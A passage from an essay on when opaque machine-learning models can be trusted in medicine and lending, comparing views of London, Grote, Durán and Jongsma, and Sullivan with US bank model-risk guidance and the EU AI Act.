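Much in medical history supports the second step. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without being sure why it steadies patients' moods. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

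London warns that a blanket preference for simpler models can kill people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a cancer. A black box that detects 95% of cases misses 25 of them, while an interpretable model that detects 90% misses 50. Someone who prefers the interpretable model has to show that being able to read it prevents at least as much harm as the 25 additional missed cases cause.

London also argues that the model in the pneumonia case correctly predicted who would die under usual care, including among asthmatics. The mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who needs usual care. London recommends validating a model for each specific decision and using it only for those decisions.

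This remedy would have protected the asthmatic patients, but it depends on somebody noticing that the two decisions are different. The researchers in the 1990s noticed this after reading the asthma rule.

### Do trial results for models travel as well as trial results for drugs?

Grote's main objection concerns distribution shift. If a drug trial includes all the relevant patient groups, doctors often expect its result to hold outside the trial, but a model's performance can collapse in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a program for detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. It had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the program could not grade.

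When doctors extend the result of a drug trial to new patients, they rely on background knowledge as well as the drug's record. Even if they don't know the drug's mechanism, they know that its effect depends mainly on the body, and that bodies work in much the same way in two neighbouring hospitals. A model's accuracy also depends on cameras, record-keeping and the habits of staff, which can differ between those hospitals.

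The objection is weaker against London's full position than against a simple appeal to test scores. London wants developers to test models on several datasets that reflect the range of real settings, to look for the conditions in which accuracy drops, and to keep auditing models in use. A hospital that did all this would have a good chance of discovering the lighting problem, but it would do so by collecting data from the new setting, and the dispute is hardest to settle before anyone has that data.

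Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials above expert opinion and laboratory studies, but according to Grote, it admits evidence about mechanisms when no clinical evidence is available. By the same standard, a hospital considering a model that nobody has tested on patients like its own has a reason to ask how the model works.

### Computational reliabilism

London judges a model by its results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also consider the process that produces them. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the model is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor who uses a program to calculate chemotherapy doses does not have to follow the calculation, but needs reason to think the program usually gets the dose right.

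They take four such grounds, or reliability indicators, from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge: specialists assess the model and its results.

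Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a second program, P, uses a heatmap to explain the decisions of a black box, A. A doctor has no reason to believe that the heatmap shows how A works, unless the doctor already has reason to trust P. If P is opaque too, trusting P raises the same problem as trusting A.

This is a good argument against accepting post-hoc explanations at face value. It has less force if people can check P's claims by experiment, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the source tag out of horse photographs. It has almost no force against a list of three rules, because the rules are the model and readers don't need a second program to explain it.

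Durán and Jongsma's formal definition of reliability compares two probabilities:

P(the next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(the next results are trustworthy, given that earlier ones were right by luck)

Grote finds this too weak, because a model only slightly better than the poor one it replaced would count as reliable. Grote also complains that nobody has said how to apply the four indicators to medical models, or how accurate and robust a model has to be to pass.

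Their position on transparency is not entirely clear either. They say computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later propose it as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable.

A justified belief in a prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The program's track record gives both doctors the same reason to believe the prediction, but they still have to weigh the harms of treating against the harms of waiting.

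### Reliable for which patients?

Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that a program's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. This is a problem for any argument from a track record, because people can draw different conclusions from the same record depending on which cases they count.

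Return to the classifier that follows the scanner mark. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size use it, nine of them like hospital A and one like hospital B. A doctor at hospital B wants to know how far to trust it about a patient whose mark and sign of disease disagree:

| Cases the doctor counts | Share the classifier gets right |
|---|---|
| All patients at the ten hospitals | 90.5% |
| All patients at hospital B | 50% |
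| Patients at hospital B whose mark and sign disagree | 10% |

All three figures correctly describe the classifier's record. The doctor should use the last one and assume that the classifier is wrong, but to choose that figure, the doctor has to know that the hospital and the disagreement affect its reliability. Philosophers who define knowledge in terms of reliable processes face a general form of this difficulty, which they call the generality problem, because any process belongs to many types and some types are more reliable than others.

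A doctor with enough labelled cases from hospital B could find the right group by breaking down the results. Before those cases exist, the doctor needs a reason to think hospital B is different. Among Durán and Jongsma's indicators, validation and past implementations are less useful here because they mostly describe places where people have already used the model. Robustness analysis can show that the output changes with the mark, and an expert may know that hospital B doesn't send its sickest patients to one scanner. Together, these would warn the doctor in advance.

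Because a model's reliability is relative to a population, a good track record is not enough by itself to justify trusting the model. This does not show that the model has to be interpretable. Knowledge of the hospitals and experiments on the model may provide the missing reason for trust, even if the model remains opaque.

### Running a model instead of reading it

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that other methods may serve those purposes as well or better. She therefore opposed treating interpretability as a goal in its own right. Grote counts Krishnan among the pragmatists, who regard opacity as a problem only when it interferes with a particular purpose.

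The advice that developers compare methods by how well they predict is hard to fault if the purpose is to predict how a classifier will behave on new data. In Li and colleagues' experiment with brackets, for example, attention patterns predicted a model's behaviour better than its training settings did, but only when those settings were new.

*Trust in AI* goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It starts from a "trust contract", which specifies a population, one or more tasks and a standard of success. A user's trust should match

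P(the model meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

The paper then distinguishes levels of access to a model. At level 1, people know the model exists but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input. At level 3, they can also see how it works. The argument that level 2 is enough is short:

1. Whether to trust a model depends on how it will behave on the population and tasks in the contract.
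2. A person with level 2 access can measure its behaviour on any data and any task.
3. That person can therefore evaluate whether to trust the model without seeing inside it.

The second step assumes that the person has data from the right population. The scanner-mark classifier has only four possible inputs, so anyone who can run it can work out its entire rule in four tries. They could learn the same rule by reading its two weights, but they can't learn from either method how reliable the mark is at hospital B.

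Reading a model's workings has an advantage over testing it when there are too many possible inputs to try. *Trust in AI* accepts much of this argument. When nobody has data from the population the contract covers, users have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and interpretability can provide some of that evidence with little or no new data.

According to the paper, interpretability is especially good at exposing failures. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the photographs, a developer can expect it to fail on sauce without a spoon. Finding dozens of sensible features in a network would be much weaker evidence that it will succeed.

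*Trust in AI* compares models with computer programs to show that interpretability is not sufficient for trust. A programmer can trust a very short program after reading it, but has to run tests on a long one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about a piece of code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Computability theory shows that no general method can settle every question about a program's behaviour by inspecting its code.

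The paper's title claims that black-box interaction is both necessary and sufficient. This is stronger than the paper's argument, which allows that reading alone can be enough for a simple model with a simple contract. The sufficiency claim holds in principle for someone with unlimited data from the right population, but developers who face a shift usually lack such data.

A good record can also make people slow to notice that conditions have changed. *Trust in AI* mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after an altimeter failed and the pilots kept relying on the autopilot. People can also trust automation too little, as the captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* did when he departed from the computer's route and struck a reef.

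### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks when a model can help people understand the phenomenon it models. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. This argument is also relevant to the separate question of whether to trust a classifier.

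The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation so simple that anyone can follow every step. He placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay put with 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. But until researchers studied people's preferences in real cities many years later, the model showed only how segregation could arise, not why it had arisen anywhere.

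Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to investigate it |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Mixed: the network seems to depend partly on doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak as evidence about biological causes: the network uses grooming and the conventions of profile pictures |

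The third network scored 91% for men and 83% for women when it had five pictures of each person, so a network can score well despite a weak link. It relied on grooming and picture conventions, which vary between countries, decades and kinds of photograph, so there is also reason to expect it to do worse under shift. The melanoma network had a shift problem too. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, and Sullivan describes it as unreliable on other skin tones. People could foresee that limit from the training photographs without examining the network's connections.

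The link also requires evidence about the model, however. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, but that doesn't show that a particular network relies on the mole rather than on something else in the picture. Sullivan accepts that developers need to check for such proxies and considers saliency maps good enough for this, which is optimistic given the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found.

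Sullivan's account gives better grounds for trusting a model after a distribution shift than reliability alone does, because it requires evidence about why the model's inputs are connected to what it predicts. That evidence can indicate where the connection will hold. But the account doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that developers need both stronger external validation and more transparency when a mistake would do more harm.

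### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the model guidance that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the two kinds of evidence separate:

- Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements its developers made.
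- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

A good result on one does not replace the other. The guidance also recommends ongoing monitoring, in case products, clients or market conditions change. It notes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if a bank misapplies it, and advises further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. London proposed much the same remedy for the asthma case.

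The guidance does not tell banks to avoid black boxes. Where assessing the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models. A bank could therefore use post-hoc explanations, despite their weaknesses, to support a claim that its model is conceptually sound.

The agencies do not enforce the guidance as rules, and they say they will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the kinds the guidance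 excludes.

*Trust in AI* notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the main factors behind the decision. The applicant can use those factors to challenge a mistake, but they are little help in judging whether the model will remain accurate in a recession.

### Transparency and accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed technical requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), Article 13 covers the information providers give to organisations using a system, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness.

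Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. This is much weaker than what Rudin demands, because a provider can comply without making the model's whole decision rule readable. Article 10 is more relevant to distribution shift because it covers the data behind a system, including assumptions about what the data measure and whether they suit the setting where people will use the system.

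Mukundan and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot justify relying on a system. For example, an employer might use a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and reject an applicant with a low score as not diligent enough. But people also leave jobs because of poor conditions or better offers, so the model does not measure diligence. Its predictions may also not hold for applicants unlike those the employer has hired before, since the employer has no record of how long such people would have stayed.

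They consider detecting diabetic retinopathy a better-supported use, because the disease has visible signs in the retina and researchers have compared a model's answers with those of ophthalmologists. A hospital would still need evidence about its own patients and image quality, as the poor lighting in Thailand showed.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" before relying on a system for consequential decisions. In it, the institution would state exactly what it claims from the system's output, give the evidence and assumptions behind that claim, and specify the people and settings the claim covers. If the evidence turned out not to support the claim, the institution would have to narrow the system's use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions already made.
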